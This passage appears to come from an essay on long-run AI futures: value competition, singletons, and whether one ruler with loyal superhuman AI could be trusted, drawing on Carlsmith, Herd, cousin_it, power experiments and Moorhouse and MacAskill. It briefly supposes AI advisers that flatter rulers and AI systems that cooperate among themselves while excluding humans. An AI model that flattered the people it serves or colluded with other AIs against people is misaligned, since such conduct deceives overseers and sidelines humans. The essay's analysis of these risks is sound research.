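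Losses might be limited even then if stars are easy to defend. An attacker has to carry everything across vast distances, while a defender can use the resources of a whole star system. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought it about 80% likely that whoever arrives first can defend a claim with few resources, and estimated that ignoring the locusts would lose around 20% of the future's value. Other commenters pointed out that the most efficient structures might be too big to dodge an attack, and that physics might allow a small group to destroy everything. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are about space warfare, and it seems too early to rely on any of these estimates.

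### Other ways to lose

Good people also have disadvantages that don't depend on locusts or spaceships, the most familiar being that they refuse to do certain things. Someone who won't lie, steal or threaten can't copy a rival who does. Honesty helps because people prefer to deal with those they trust, but this advantage shrinks if a liar needs to succeed only once. The most efficient way to run an economy might also involve tyranny or the suffering of digital workers. Liberal societies have competed well for the past century or so, but Carlsmith considers this weak evidence about the full range of possible societies.

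Protecting human beings also takes a lot of resources. They need food, air and moderate temperatures, and an enemy can threaten them with a disease that wouldn't affect a computer. A rival that didn't care about any living thing could put its machines wherever energy was easiest to get, and enemies couldn't gain leverage over it by threatening people.

Some competitors may not mind what their AI successors want. They can skip the tests that a careful owner will run to check that each new system shares her values before she gives it any power, so they can adopt better designs sooner. Reliable copying wouldn't remove the careful owner's disadvantage, because she would still have to check new systems that are more capable than their predecessors. Britain's American colonies are a loose parallel. Britain lost control of them, but they spread its language and much of its law across a continent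 that a more cautious country might never have settled.

Failing to reflect can be an advantage in the same way. A company that never asks whether its digital workers suffer avoids the cost of finding out and of treating them better. In a race to claim territory, anyone who stops to think about what to do with it may arrive too late. A competitor that rushed ahead might agree, after some thought, that it had done something terrible.

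Carlsmith admits that this argument gives him an unfair advantage, because for any set of values he can invent a rival with no scruples and nothing to protect. Real rivals may have scruples too, and children and cities to defend. Agents with good values need to compete successfully only against rivals that somebody actually creates, so much depends on which AI systems people build and how much power those systems get.

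### Patience and wealth

Markets may select among values even if everyone obeys the law. In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) studied who keeps wealth in a market over the very long run. They assumed that people can trade every future good and insure against every risk (complete markets), and that the economy's total output stays within limits. In that setting, who keeps wealth depends only on patience and accurate beliefs, not on attitudes to risk or whether people's goals are good.

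The argument about patience is short. Suppose Ann and Bob have the same beliefs but Ann is more patient. Each year further off, a unit of wellbeing counts for *α* times as much to her and *β* times as much to him, with *α* greater than *β*. Both face the same prices, and both plan their spending so that the last pound is worth the same to them in every year once they allow for prices and their own impatience. If we write *a* and *b* for the extra wellbeing that Ann and Bob would get from a little more consumption in year *t*, it follows that

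*a*/*b* = *k*(*β*/*α*)^*t*

where *k* is a constant. The right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Since there is a limit to how much Ann can consume, *a* can't fall to zero, so *b* must grow without limit. Bob can value a little more consumption that highly only if he has almost nothing left.

False beliefs have a similar effect. If Bob is as patient as Ann but bets each year as though a fair coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, while Ann bets at the true odds, his wealth falls behind hers by about 2% a year on average. Blume and Easley also show that these results can fail when markets are incomplete, as real ones are, and that people with false beliefs can then drive out people with true ones.

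In a simpler example, two fortunes start out equal and earn the same return, but one owner spends 1% of her fortune each year and the other spends nothing. Whether she spends the money on yachts or on feeding the hungry, the other fortune will be (1/0.99)^*t* times as large as hers after *t* years. That is about 2.7 times as large after a century, 150 times after 500 years, and over 23,000 times after a thousand.

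People who care about others might do well in a long competition. Someone who wants to enjoy her own money has to spend it before she dies, whereas an altruist who cares as much about people born in a thousand years as about people alive today has a reason to save for them. If most selfish people are impatient and some altruists are very patient, wealth could gradually move to the altruists.

Competition for wealth selects for patience, which is compatible with almost any aim. Many altruists want to help people who are suffering now, so they give their money away and lose influence. Even altruists who save must eventually spend the money to do any good, while someone who loves accumulation never has to stop. Selfish people would have reason to save if they expected AI-assisted medicine to keep them alive indefinitely. So would a family dynasty, a company or an AI system that simply wanted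 to own more.

Unspent wealth does little direct harm, and the extra capital might make other people better off. The danger is that wealth can buy armies, laws, or the first claim to new territory.

### Whether competition produces good values

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that people who expect competition to remove human values overlook where those values came from. In a keynote at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025, he pointed out that evolution produced love, friendship and curiosity under fierce competition. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight each other, so creatures that care about their companions often do well. Anger at cheats helps to keep cooperation going. He adds that societies later turned these drives into ideals such as justice and charity, which helped larger groups work together.

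He also doubts that competition makes everything the same. Plankton compete intensely for light in an ocean with few separate habitats, yet there are a great many species. When one species does very well, others gain by specialising against it, which prevents it from taking over. Similarly, many AI systems with moderately good values could band together against one whose only goal was to make paperclips.

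Millidge lists conditions for this to work:

- the parties have roughly equal power;
- they can gain from working together;
- they meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and can communicate well;
- they can't calculate exactly when betrayal would pay, so they follow general rules such as not stealing.

AI systems may meet some of these conditions better than people do, since they could have perfect memories and might be able to inspect each other's thoughts. They might fail the last one, because a system with enough computing power could work out each time whether to keep its word. The first condition is the most worrying for humans, because AI systems might have roughly equal power among themselves while people have far less.

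One commenter on the keynote observed that people have cooperated with others of similar power but treated other animals badly, which is a discouraging precedent. Another distinguished caring about a friend for her own sake from cooperating for one's own benefit, since only someone who cares will stay loyal once the benefit ends. Millidge replied that competition can produce goodness but doesn't always do so, and that cooperation among AIs might neither include humans nor match what we think of as good. This is a large concession. His argument gives us reason to expect trade and alliances in a competitive future, perhaps even something like friendship, but little reason to expect them to include people.

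Hanson is less worried about values changing. He has long argued that our distant ancestors would have disliked many of our values, and that we should expect our descendants, including artificial ones, to differ from us too. Hanson (2003) also argues that without unified control of the universe, nobody can take control of evolution, so the preferences that leave the most descendants will come to dominate. If he is right, trying to make today's values permanent would be futile and rather arrogant.

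This has some merit, because few people today would want their ancestors to have fixed the values of 1500. But we can justify many of the changes since then, such as the abolition of slavery. A change that happened only because it helped some agents multiply would have no such justification. And if Bostrom's uploads stopped being conscious, there would be no descendants with different values to respect.

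Even a locust world might contain conscious beings. Carlsmith notes that its inhabitants would have to be very intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals. If any mind that understands itself and its surroundings is conscious, competition would preserve consciousness because such minds are useful, but nobody understands consciousness well enough to know whether that condition holds. Carlsmith thinks the chance that such a world would be extremely bad is high enough to rule out simply letting competition run.

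### Three ways to end the contest

Assadi identifies three conditions under which humanity could still choose its future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but that nobody wants. Independent states could do the same if they coordinated strongly. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a community could ignore its rivals. The Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean, for example, kept hunting and gathering long after farmers had taken over the mainland, because for most of that time no farmers could reach them.

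If none of these conditions holds, Assadi thinks it is hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future. This gives a lower bound on its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence)

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. Someone who gives each condition a 60% chance should put at least 6.4% on an evolutionary future. To get below 1%, she would need to be about 79% confident in each. The true figure could be higher, because the conditions only make choice possible. A world government might choose badly, or break up after a million years with most of the future still to come.

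Either of the first two conditions could create a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a state, a ruler, an AI or a binding agreement. Bostrom argued in 2004 that under some conditions only global coordination could stop evolution from eliminating everything we care about. Alexander hoped for a superintelligent AI with human values, powerful enough to end all the races at once.

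Millidge suspects that competition might produce a singleton anyway. Empires have usually stopped growing because their rulers couldn't rely on distant generals, but an AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Groups of AIs might also merge until joining the largest group was everyone's best option. Millidge hopes that a group that had to attract members would adopt values most of them could accept. But the need to attract members wouldn't give the group a reason to accommodate those with nothing to offer it.

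A singleton created to contain competition would need very wide powers, because it would have to stop people from building AI systems with locust-like values, or at least keep those systems from growing. Carlsmith says this could mean limits on space settlement, reproduction, military power and technological progress. He finds these measures frightening, partly because someone who sets out to build a wise and limited authority may end up with a stagnant or totalitarian one. He still thinks the best futures would require a good deal of control over competition.

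A world government would most endanger the correction condition, because it would have no outside rivals to discredit or defeat it. Hanson suggests that without competition, it might also work less and less well.

Assadi therefore thinks that agreements between states may be more promising than world government. An agreement could, for instance, ban only AI systems that exist to multiply and leave its members free to compete in other ways. But an agreement strong enough to stop a determined cheat would need inspectors and weapons, and the people or machines that controlled them would have much of the power of a world government. Whether this would be better than continued competition depends largely on who they were and whether anyone could remove them.

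## Could one ruler or a small group be trusted with control?

If competition is so dangerous, it might be safer for one person or a small group to win. This idea frightens many people, but few have examined it closely. In August 2026 the alignment researcher Seth Herd argued that one person with secure control of a loyal, superhumanly capable AI would probably bring about a good future. He published a summary of his argument beside an opposing statement by a writer who uses the name cousin_it. They had spent about a month revising their statements in response to each other, and they still disagreed.

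Herd's argument has four premises:

1. Most people wish others more good than ill, and powerful people are only modestly worse than average.
2. Past rulers did most of their harm because they feared rivals, needed other people's labour or land, or had bad information.
3. Absolute, secure power with an honest AI adviser would remove all of these causes.
4. A ruler in that position would become a better person over decades or centuries.

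He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90% to 99%, and the chance of a very bad one at 1% to 10%. He says his uncertainty is large and he would prefer to slow AI development. He defends a single ruler only as less risky than giving nearly everyone very strong AI.

### When generosity is cheap

Herd thinks nearly everyone is "basically good", meaning that they wish others well more than they wish them harm. In the past, this mild good will often did little for a ruler's subjects because acting on it was expensive. Russian nobles who freed their serfs, for example, would have made themselves poor. (Herd says he knows about this period only from asking AI systems, so the example deserves little weight.) A ruler with superhuman AI could make everyone rich with one order and hardly notice the cost.

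cousin_it replies that history puts a low ceiling on how good we can take people to be. Rich societies could easily prevent much of their homelessness, for instance, but they don't. King Leopold II treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, and cousin_it thinks the difference was how much power he had over each. Herd blames the rubber trade instead. But a ruler who didn't need anyone's labour might treat people as the early United States treated Native Americans, whose work it didn't need and whose land it took. He might also design new creatures that he liked better than us.

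Herd is probably right that it would help if a ruler could be generous with little sacrifice, but the ruler could satisfy every other wish easily too. If a slight wish for other people's happiness is enough for the ruler to make them rich, then the ruler could also convert them to his or her religion because of a slight preference. Herd expects some of this, joking that we might have to celebrate the ruler with a weekly holiday, which seems acceptable in an otherwise wonderful world. But a ruler's ordinary prejudices could lead to much worse impositions, and nobody would be able to refuse them.

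### Fear and bad information

The most convincing part of Herd's explanation of past tyranny is fear. A king who lost his throne might also lose his life and his family, so he had reason to strike at possible rivals early. A ruler whom nobody could overthrow would have no such reason.

Herd's best example of bad information reaching a ruler is the "Ryazan miracle" in the Soviet Union. A regional party chief assured Nikita Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed in later years. Herd believes that famines caused by mismanagement killed at least ten times as many people under dictators as malice did, though he says the estimate depends on how many of the deaths rulers foresaw and accepted.

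Dictators are often ignorant because they punish people who bring bad news. In July 1959 China's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, told Mao Zedong that the Great Leap Forward was going badly wrong. Mao removed him from office, and the famine lasted until 1961.

A ruler couldn't frighten an AI adviser, but he could order it to be more agreeable. Herd thinks a highly capable AI would flatter him only if he asked it to, and that he would remember asking, so fooling himself this way would be harder than ordinary self-deception. cousin_it expects rulers to want a yes-man AI from the start, as they have always wanted yes-men. A ruler might also ask for flattery without thinking of it that way, by telling the adviser to be constructive or to stop reopening matters he had settled. Herd concedes that leaders tend to collect sycophants and persist with bad decisions.

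### What experiments on power have found

It is hard to learn from real rulers whether power corrupts, because corrupt people may be more likely to seek it. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by giving people power at random. In the first experiment, 162 students at a Swiss business school decided how to share money with followers who sat in the same room and had no say. By default, a leader received 220 points and each follower 190. Leaders could take another 50 points for themselves, which reduced their followers' total by 60. Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had an extra option that gained them 150 points and reduced their followers' total by 180.

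*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 149 leaders at another European university. The table shows how often leaders in the two experiments made a selfish choice, meaning one that gained them less than it cost their followers. The first set of figures comes from a statistical model and the second from simple counts.

| Followers | Options | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
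|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 39% | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 61% | 26% |
| 1 | 4 | 59% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 78% | 47% |

Leaders with more options were more selfish in both experiments, but leaders with more followers were more selfish only in the first. The design also doesn't separate the effect of power from that of temptation. The fourth option tripled what a leader could gain, and when a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20. Some leaders may have behaved worse simply because selfishness earned them more points or seemed to do less harm.

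The second experiment by Bendahan and colleagues gives stronger evidence that gaining power makes leaders more selfish. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked participants what a responsible leader should do, and almost 97% chose the default or something more generous. They then appointed 168 leaders, who made 15 decisions each. Partway through, 72 of these leaders received two more followers, and later they could also choose the most selfish option. Among leaders who had earlier rejected selfish choices, 47% of those with constant power kept rejecting them in the later rounds, compared with 19% of those who gained power. Leaders who scored high on a personality test for honesty began less selfishly, but honesty didn't protect them from the effect of growing power. The effect was strongest in leaders with high testosterone.

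These leaders were anonymous, and their followers couldn't punish or replace them. So fear of losing power can't explain their behaviour, which counts against Herd's view that rulers behave badly mainly because they feel threatened. But the leaders wanted the money, and a ruler who already owned everything might not want more.

The researchers' own model shows why this matters. If *x* is the amount a leader takes and *n* is the most that a social norm allows, the leader's wellbeing is

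*U* = *L* + *lx* − *c* × max(*x* − *n*, 0)

where *L* is the leader's starting payoff, *l* is the gain from taking one more unit, and *c* is the discomfort of going one unit beyond the norm. The leader breaks the norm whenever *l* is greater than *c*. The researchers assume that power reduces *c*, because powerful people feel less bound by norms and notice less of the harm they do. In these terms, Herd is claiming that absolute power would also reduce *l*. If *l* fell to zero, even a faint conscience would be enough to restrain the ruler.

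This seems plausible for food, houses and money. It is less plausible for admiration and obedience, which a ruler can get only from other people, or for a religious or political mission that he never considers finished.

A few results are more encouraging. Giurge and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Handgraaf and others, in which people divided money more selfishly when they had more power, but less selfishly when the other person had no power at all. Perhaps people feel responsible for someone who is completely helpless. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing absolute power, but someone who feels responsible for a stranger during a short game may not feel that way about billions of people for decades.

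Character may also matter more than the honesty result suggests. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by DeCelles and three co-authors, reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. People who felt powerful were more selfish only if being a moral person was not central to how they saw themselves. The researchers proposed that power makes people less selfish when being moral is central to how they see themselves. If they are right, absolute power would make good rulers better and bad ones worse, so it would matter a great deal who got it.

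### Who would win the struggle for control

Rulers are not chosen at random, so we can't assume that one would have an ordinary person's character. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that people with strongly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits are more likely than others to seek and gain power. They point to Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Dead dictators are hard to diagnose from the historical record, and these three are the examples one would choose to support the argument. Still, ruthlessness probably helps in a violent struggle for power.

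Herd agrees that malevolent people are overrepresented among the powerful. From his reading in psychology, he thinks that less than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others. Suppose the figure is exactly 1%, and that such people are *k* times as likely as anyone else to gain control. The chance that the winner is one of them is then

0.01*k*/(0.01*k* + 0.99)

The chance is about 5% if *k* is 5, 9% if *k* is 10, and 17% if *k* is 20. Herd's upper estimate of 10% therefore allows for quite strong selection, but not for the strongest one could reasonably fear.

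Herd replies that people also gain power by seeming trustworthy and cooperative, because they need supporters. This is true of many politicians and executives. But someone who seized power with loyal AI would need far fewer supporters, so fewer people would have had the chance to judge his character and refuse to help. A person who takes permanent control illegally has also already shown that he will ignore limits others set. Herd thinks decent people might do the same if their AI told them that the alternative was disaster, but an ambitious person would believe that advice very easily.

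### Would secure rulers improve?

Herd's argument relies more on the ruler improving over time than on the ruler starting with good values. He imagines a ruler who is immune to threats but still hears critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon. Sooner or later, the ruler asks his AI whether they have a point. Herd believes that people grow when they face criticism while they are safe and have honest advisers, and this ruler would have centuries to grow. Whether such reflection leads different people to the same values is a separate dispute.

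One reader objected that comfort makes people complacent. People often do the hard work of changing themselves because something in their lives has gone wrong, and a ruler with every distraction available might never need to. The reader compared the ruler to a three-year-old who gets whatever he asks for and faces difficulty only when he requests it. The child would probably not grow into the best version of himself. An adult ruler would have more sense, but would be just as free to avoid anything unpleasant.

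Mead (2018) favours the idea that power corrupts people by making them feel entitled to exploit others, especially if they have high testosterone. Security wouldn't obviously prevent that, and a ruler who felt entitled to his position would have little reason to examine himself.

The same reader also raised an objection that more time cannot overcome. Each day there is a small chance that the ruler will ask his AI to help him become wiser. But there is also some chance that he will ask for something that prevents later growth, such as being made permanently certain of his religion or content with his life as it is. If these chances are *a* and *b* per day and stay constant, the probability that he asks for wisdom first is *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the second request is three times as likely as the first, that probability is 25%, whether he lives for a thousand years or a million.

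Herd thinks someone with secure power is unlikely to commit himself to a fixed path, because he would be giving up freedom. A ruler who saw it that way would hesitate, but a believer might see the commitment as protecting his faith, and someone who wanted to be happy forever might not realise he was giving anything up.

The adviser would also influence what kind of person the ruler became. It might point out contradictions in what he said and help him resolve them. It might instead tell him, correctly, that he would feel more fulfilled if he studied Confucianism or Scientology. An honest adviser could do either. Suppose the ruler would approve a plan only if he heard about its benefits before its drawbacks. Even an honest adviser has to choose an order, and over thousands of conversations such choices could turn the ruler into a different person. Whoever trained the adviser would then share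 the ruler's power, perhaps without his knowledge.

### How much depends on one person

Growth figures give some idea of how much a country's fortunes depend on its leader. But leaders often lose office because the economy is doing badly, so a recovery under a successor is weak evidence that the change of leader helped. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) studied 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of these deaths had nothing to do with the economy. If leaders made no difference, growth should have changed no more around the deaths than at other times in the same countries.

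Economic growth changed considerably more when a leader died in office than at other times. Jones and Olken estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year, which after twenty years would make a country about a third richer than it would have been under an average leader. The effect appeared in autocracies, especially where no party or legislature could contest the leader's rule. They found no effect in democracies, but only about 22 of the leaders who died were democratic, too few to rule out a modest effect.

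These results concern how much leaders differ, so they don't imply that autocrats are worse on average. An unconstrained ruler is a bigger gamble for a country, and some countries end up better off.

It is very difficult to tell which rulers have improved their countries' growth. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) could not distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for 93% of the 650 leaders with complete data and at least three years in office. Autocrats' true effects seemed to vary more than democrats', but growth under autocrats also depended more on luck, so they were not overrepresented among the 45 or so leaders whose effects could be distinguished from zero.

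Judging leaders by their country's average growth rate turned out to produce larger errors than assuming that all leaders were equally good. Easterly and Pennings recommend dividing the gap between each leader's record and the typical one by six, so a leader whose country grew six percentage points faster than expected would get credit for about one. Their highest estimate was for Seretse Khama of Botswana, who is already famous as a good leader. The most clearly harmful leader was Raoul Cédras, a largely forgotten general who overthrew Haiti's first democratically elected president and brought on severe foreign sanctions.

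Growth is a poor measure of how someone would use absolute power, and a ruler with superhuman AI could probably produce growth whatever his character. But anyone choosing a ruler would have to judge candidates by what they did with much less power. If economists can't identify the good autocrats with decades of data on something as measurable as growth, we should doubt claims that a particular politician or chief executive would rule the world well. The ruler's choices would also matter more than those of any autocrat so far, because today's autocrats still need other people to carry out their decisions.

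### Working out the gamble

Herd's estimates sound favourable, but whether the gamble is worth taking depends on how bad the bad outcomes are. Suppose a good outcome is worth 1, having no future at all is worth 0, and a very bad outcome is worth −*b*. If the chance of the very bad outcome is *p*, the expected value of the gamble is

(1 − *p*) − *pb*

The gamble breaks even when *b* = (1 − *p*)/*p*. If the very bad outcome has a 5% chance, the break-even point is where it is 19 times as bad as the good one is good. At a 1% chance it is 99 times as bad, and at 10% it is 9 times as bad.

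These figures compare one ruler with no future at all. A society that could keep power divided, or wait, should compare the gamble with that alternative instead. If the alternative is worth *v*, the gamble breaks even when *b* = (1 − *p* − *v*)/*p*. In this table, a lower figure means that a less terrible outcome would make the gamble a mistake.

| Chance of a very bad outcome | Alternative worth 0 | Alternative worth 0.5 | Alternative worth 0.9 |
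|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 49 | 9 |
| 5% | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 0 |

Herd's very bad outcome is something like a sadist with absolute power. With a loyal AI, a sadist could keep people suffering for as long, and in as large numbers, as a kind ruler could keep them happy. To judge whether 19 is a high figure, we can therefore ask how many days of great happiness would make up for one day of torture. Someone who answers ten should accept a gamble with a 5% chance of the very bad outcome if the only alternative is no future, but refuse it if she could have a future half as good without that risk. Many people would give a number much higher than ten, and some would say that no amount of happiness could make up for it.

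The gamble also depends on how good the good outcomes are. Herd's good outcomes include a world where everyone is happy but the ruler has fixed some set of traditional values for ever. On MacAskill's scale, such a world might have only a tenth of the value of the best feasible future. With a 5% risk of a very bad outcome, the gamble would then lose on average if that outcome were more than about twice as bad as the best feasible future is good.

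The possibility that the risk might be as low as 1% also doesn't help much. Someone who thinks 1%, 5% and 10% are equally likely should use their average, about 5.3%, which gives a break-even figure of roughly 18. Herd says he could find no better evidence than his own judgement, so the range is unlikely to narrow before anyone has to decide.

### Committees, boards and elected governments

Herd thinks that a small cooperative group would probably be safer than one person, because an exceptionally bad member would be less likely to get full control. If each member of a committee of five has an independent 5% chance of being malevolent, there is about a 0.1% chance that malevolent members form a majority, but a 23% chance that the committee contains at least one. The committee is therefore much safer than a single ruler with the same 5% chance of being malevolent if its members always respect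 the majority, but more than four times as dangerous if any malevolent member could use the AI to overthrow the others.

One member of a ruling committee might take control from the others. After Lenin died in 1924, the Soviet leadership was supposed to govern collectively, but by the end of the decade Stalin had defeated his colleagues one by one. An AI that refused any order without majority support could make a similar takeover harder, but it would not protect people outside the committee. The members might also be alike. If they had all come out of the same ruthless struggle, or had chosen each other for loyalty, the 5% chances would not be independent.

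A company board can normally dismiss a chief executive, but its vote, like a court's ruling, takes effect only if others carry it out. A chief executive with loyal AI workers and guards might ignore the vote. Directors also answer mainly to shareholders, so even a board that worked perfectly would give most of humanity no say.

An elected government differs in kind from both, as long as voters can remove it and somebody else will enforce the result. cousin_it notes that repeated famines killed many millions of people in India under British rule, but that there were none like them after independence. Many things changed in 1947, so we can't credit elections alone, but a government that needs votes has more reason to prevent a famine than a colonial one. An elected leader with sole command of AI soldiers and police would be in the same position as Herd's single ruler, even if he had won fairly.

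How a group takes and holds power therefore matters more than its size. On the aim condition, Herd gives some reason to hope that an ordinary person with absolute power would be fairly kind. But nobody can reliably identify such a person beforehand, and the contest for power may favour someone else.

The correction condition is a deeper problem for Herd's argument, because he expects rulers to improve once nobody can threaten them, and nobody could remove such a ruler. However, a leader can be personally safe without holding power permanently. Voters in stable democracies can replace their presidents, who usually leave office with their lives, their property and a pension, and so have much less of the fear that Herd blames for past tyranny.

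## Would powerful people come to pursue the good, or bargain their way to it?

Herd's hope for a single ruler depends on how centuries of reflection would change that ruler's moral views. If reflection leads people to the same moral view wherever they start, it hardly matters who takes power. Otherwise, a ruler could reflect honestly for a thousand years and still build a future that most people would hate. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, examines how likely such agreement is and whether bargaining between people who disagree could replace it.

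### A narrow target

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that great futures don't come about easily. If they did, we would need neither agreement nor bargaining. The paper claims that even a common-sense utopia, with a hundred billion people at a time living happily and freely, could miss most of what was possible, and its inhabitants might never notice that anything was wrong. They might own digital minds whose lives could have been far better, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. A society could also waste its resources by pursuing the wrong goods. If only conscious experience matters, friendship and achievement would use up resources that could have supported much more bliss, while a galaxy of blissful machines would be a waste if friendship and achievement matter for their own sake.

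A toy model shows how one flaw could do so much damage. Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future then scores about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand score 0.48 or more. About 1.5% of futures reach at least half that 0.48 threshold. If we added the factors instead of multiplying them, about 69% of futures would be at least half as good as the best one in a thousand. Multiplying seems right for some combinations, since freedom is worth little to someone in constant agony. It is less clear that a world of happy people who were all alike would be nearly worthless.

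Many readers will feel that they are less demanding than this, and that abundance and freedom would be enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this position easygoing liberalism, and they reply that it is surprisingly hard to turn into a consistent theory. If value grows in proportion to resources, a perfect society confined to the Milky Way would achieve about a 20-billionth of what was possible, because there are some 20 billion galaxies within reach. We can avoid this by putting an upper limit on value, but then we have to say what the limit applies to:

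- If it applies to the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, anything humanity adds is so small that its value is again roughly proportional to resources.
- If it applies only to humanity's contribution, and we total the good and the bad separately, a little suffering spoils everything. Suppose one happy solar system gets us halfway to the limit. By the same reckoning, one solar system of horrors would cost a civilisation that filled the reachable universe half its value.
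- If we subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, great futures do become easy to reach. But then, starting from a million galaxies of happiness and a million of misery, one extra happy solar system would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one.

The demanding theories have odd results too. If value is proportional to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that this can seem fanatical. MacAskill also notes that most people today probably don't rank futures on any single numerical scale, so the argument doesn't cover their views. Answering readers in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse allows that someone might want only her own area to go well and nothing repugnant to happen elsewhere. He thinks such views are harder to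 defend than they first appear but "not totally doomed". The premise is therefore fairly strong for people with ambitious moral theories and much weaker for people with modest hopes.

### What convergence would do for a dictatorship

Moral convergence means that most people with power come to hold the correct moral view and are moved to act on it. This requires them to want to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor because she thinks that is the best thing to do, but would carry on even if she learned that something else was better. A powerful person like her would keep pursuing their original aims even after learning the correct moral view.

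If convergence were reliable, even a dictatorship could be fairly safe. Any dictator would eventually work out what makes a future valuable, come to want it, and use his AI systems to bring it about. He would then meet the aim and inclusion conditions, and other people would have less need to correct him because he would correct himself. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts believed something like this. But he would still have to reflect before he fixed anything permanently, and holding power would have to leave his character good enough for him to want to reflect.

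### Agreement and progress so far

People already agree about a great deal, which is one reason to expect their moral views to converge. Almost everyone wants health, wealth and freedom, and many moral disputes turn out to be about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences.

But people want health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect agreement to break down once everyone has plenty of useful things and has to decide what to use them for. For example, someone who thinks wellbeing is pleasure and someone who thinks it means getting what you want would both support better hospitals today. But a life designed for the greatest possible pleasure might become undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the second person would see as a disaster.

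Some present agreement also results from pressure. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until the United States government pushed hard against it. In 1890 the Church's president received a revelation that it should stop, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten metres must still be close together, but after a hundred miles they could be far apart. If reflection is like a random walk, the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so after 10,000 times as much reflection they would be 100 times as far apart. The optimist disputes that reflection is like a random walk. Mathematicians who think for longer tend to agree more, because a proof can settle the matter. The comparison with walking shows only that we can't infer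 future agreement from present agreement.

Moral progress looks like better evidence, though it is open to several doubts. Over the past few centuries many societies have abolished slavery, extended the vote and given women more rights, and even dictators now pretend to run democracies. But we judge this record by modern values, so it was bound to look like an improvement. The trend may also have depended on who won particular wars, or on the needs of industrial economies, in which case it need not continue once human labour has no economic value. There may not even be a trend. MacAskill cites a 2024 paper by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, which found that the gap between Western countries and the rest of the world on questions such as divorce and homosexuality grew over forty years, though he says he hasn't vetted it.

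The record also looks different to people with other moral views. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and they now slaughter over 70 billion land animals a year. I think this example points to the best of these objections, because it holds even if past progress was genuine. Chickens can't protest, go on strike or persuade others, as slaves, workers and women did. Designers could make digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude that wrongs them. If progress has depended on victims speaking up, it may not reach those who can't, and they are the ones the inclusion condition is meant to protect.

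### Superintelligent advice and great wealth

Advanced AI might reason about ethics better than any human, and it could correct the factual mistakes behind many disagreements. People could have it simulate millions of years of their own reflection, from many starting points. But to pursue the good, they would have to want the answer and then act on it. Politicians today choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, but seldom whether those goals are wrong. Most people would probably see the person they might become after a million years of thought as an undesirable stranger. Someone buying a birthday present for their partner would probably still buy it even if they suspected that this stranger would tell them to spend the money on someone else.

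Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the adviser could simply explain its reasons, and compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. That is a good objection to relying on advice during a crisis, but it applies less to Herd's ruler, who would have centuries to follow the argument if he cared to.

Wealth might make up for weak motives. Most people want a limited amount for themselves, while there is almost no limit to how much good a person could do for others. Suppose someone's wellbeing is

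*U* = 100 ln *x* + *y*

where *x* is what he spends on himself and *y* what he spends on others, both in thousands of pounds a year. Another thousand spent on himself adds 100/*x*, and another thousand spent on others adds 1. He therefore keeps the first £100,000 and gives away everything else. With an income of £1 million he gives 90%, and with £1 billion he gives 99.99%.

Actual billionaires don't come close to this. They own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at an assumed real return of 5%, and they give away around $50 billion, or about 6% of that return. MacAskill bases this rough estimate of their giving on people with more than $30 million, who gave an estimated $190 billion in 2022. Billionaires hold about a quarter of that group's wealth, and the estimate assumes they gave at the same rate as the others. He adds that billionaires reinvest most of their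 income, so giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend. Some may also be saving in order to give later. The figures are still hard to reconcile with the idea that great wealth alone makes people generous.

Some selfish wants have no limit. A person might want to own as many galaxies as possible, or to have more shrines to himself than his rival has. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to spend a larger share of the world's wealth on altruistic aims in future, but not necessarily most of it, and not necessarily on the right aims. Patient altruists might also grow richer than everyone else by saving, but so might patient people with nearly any other aim.

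### With and without moral truths

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are objective moral truths.

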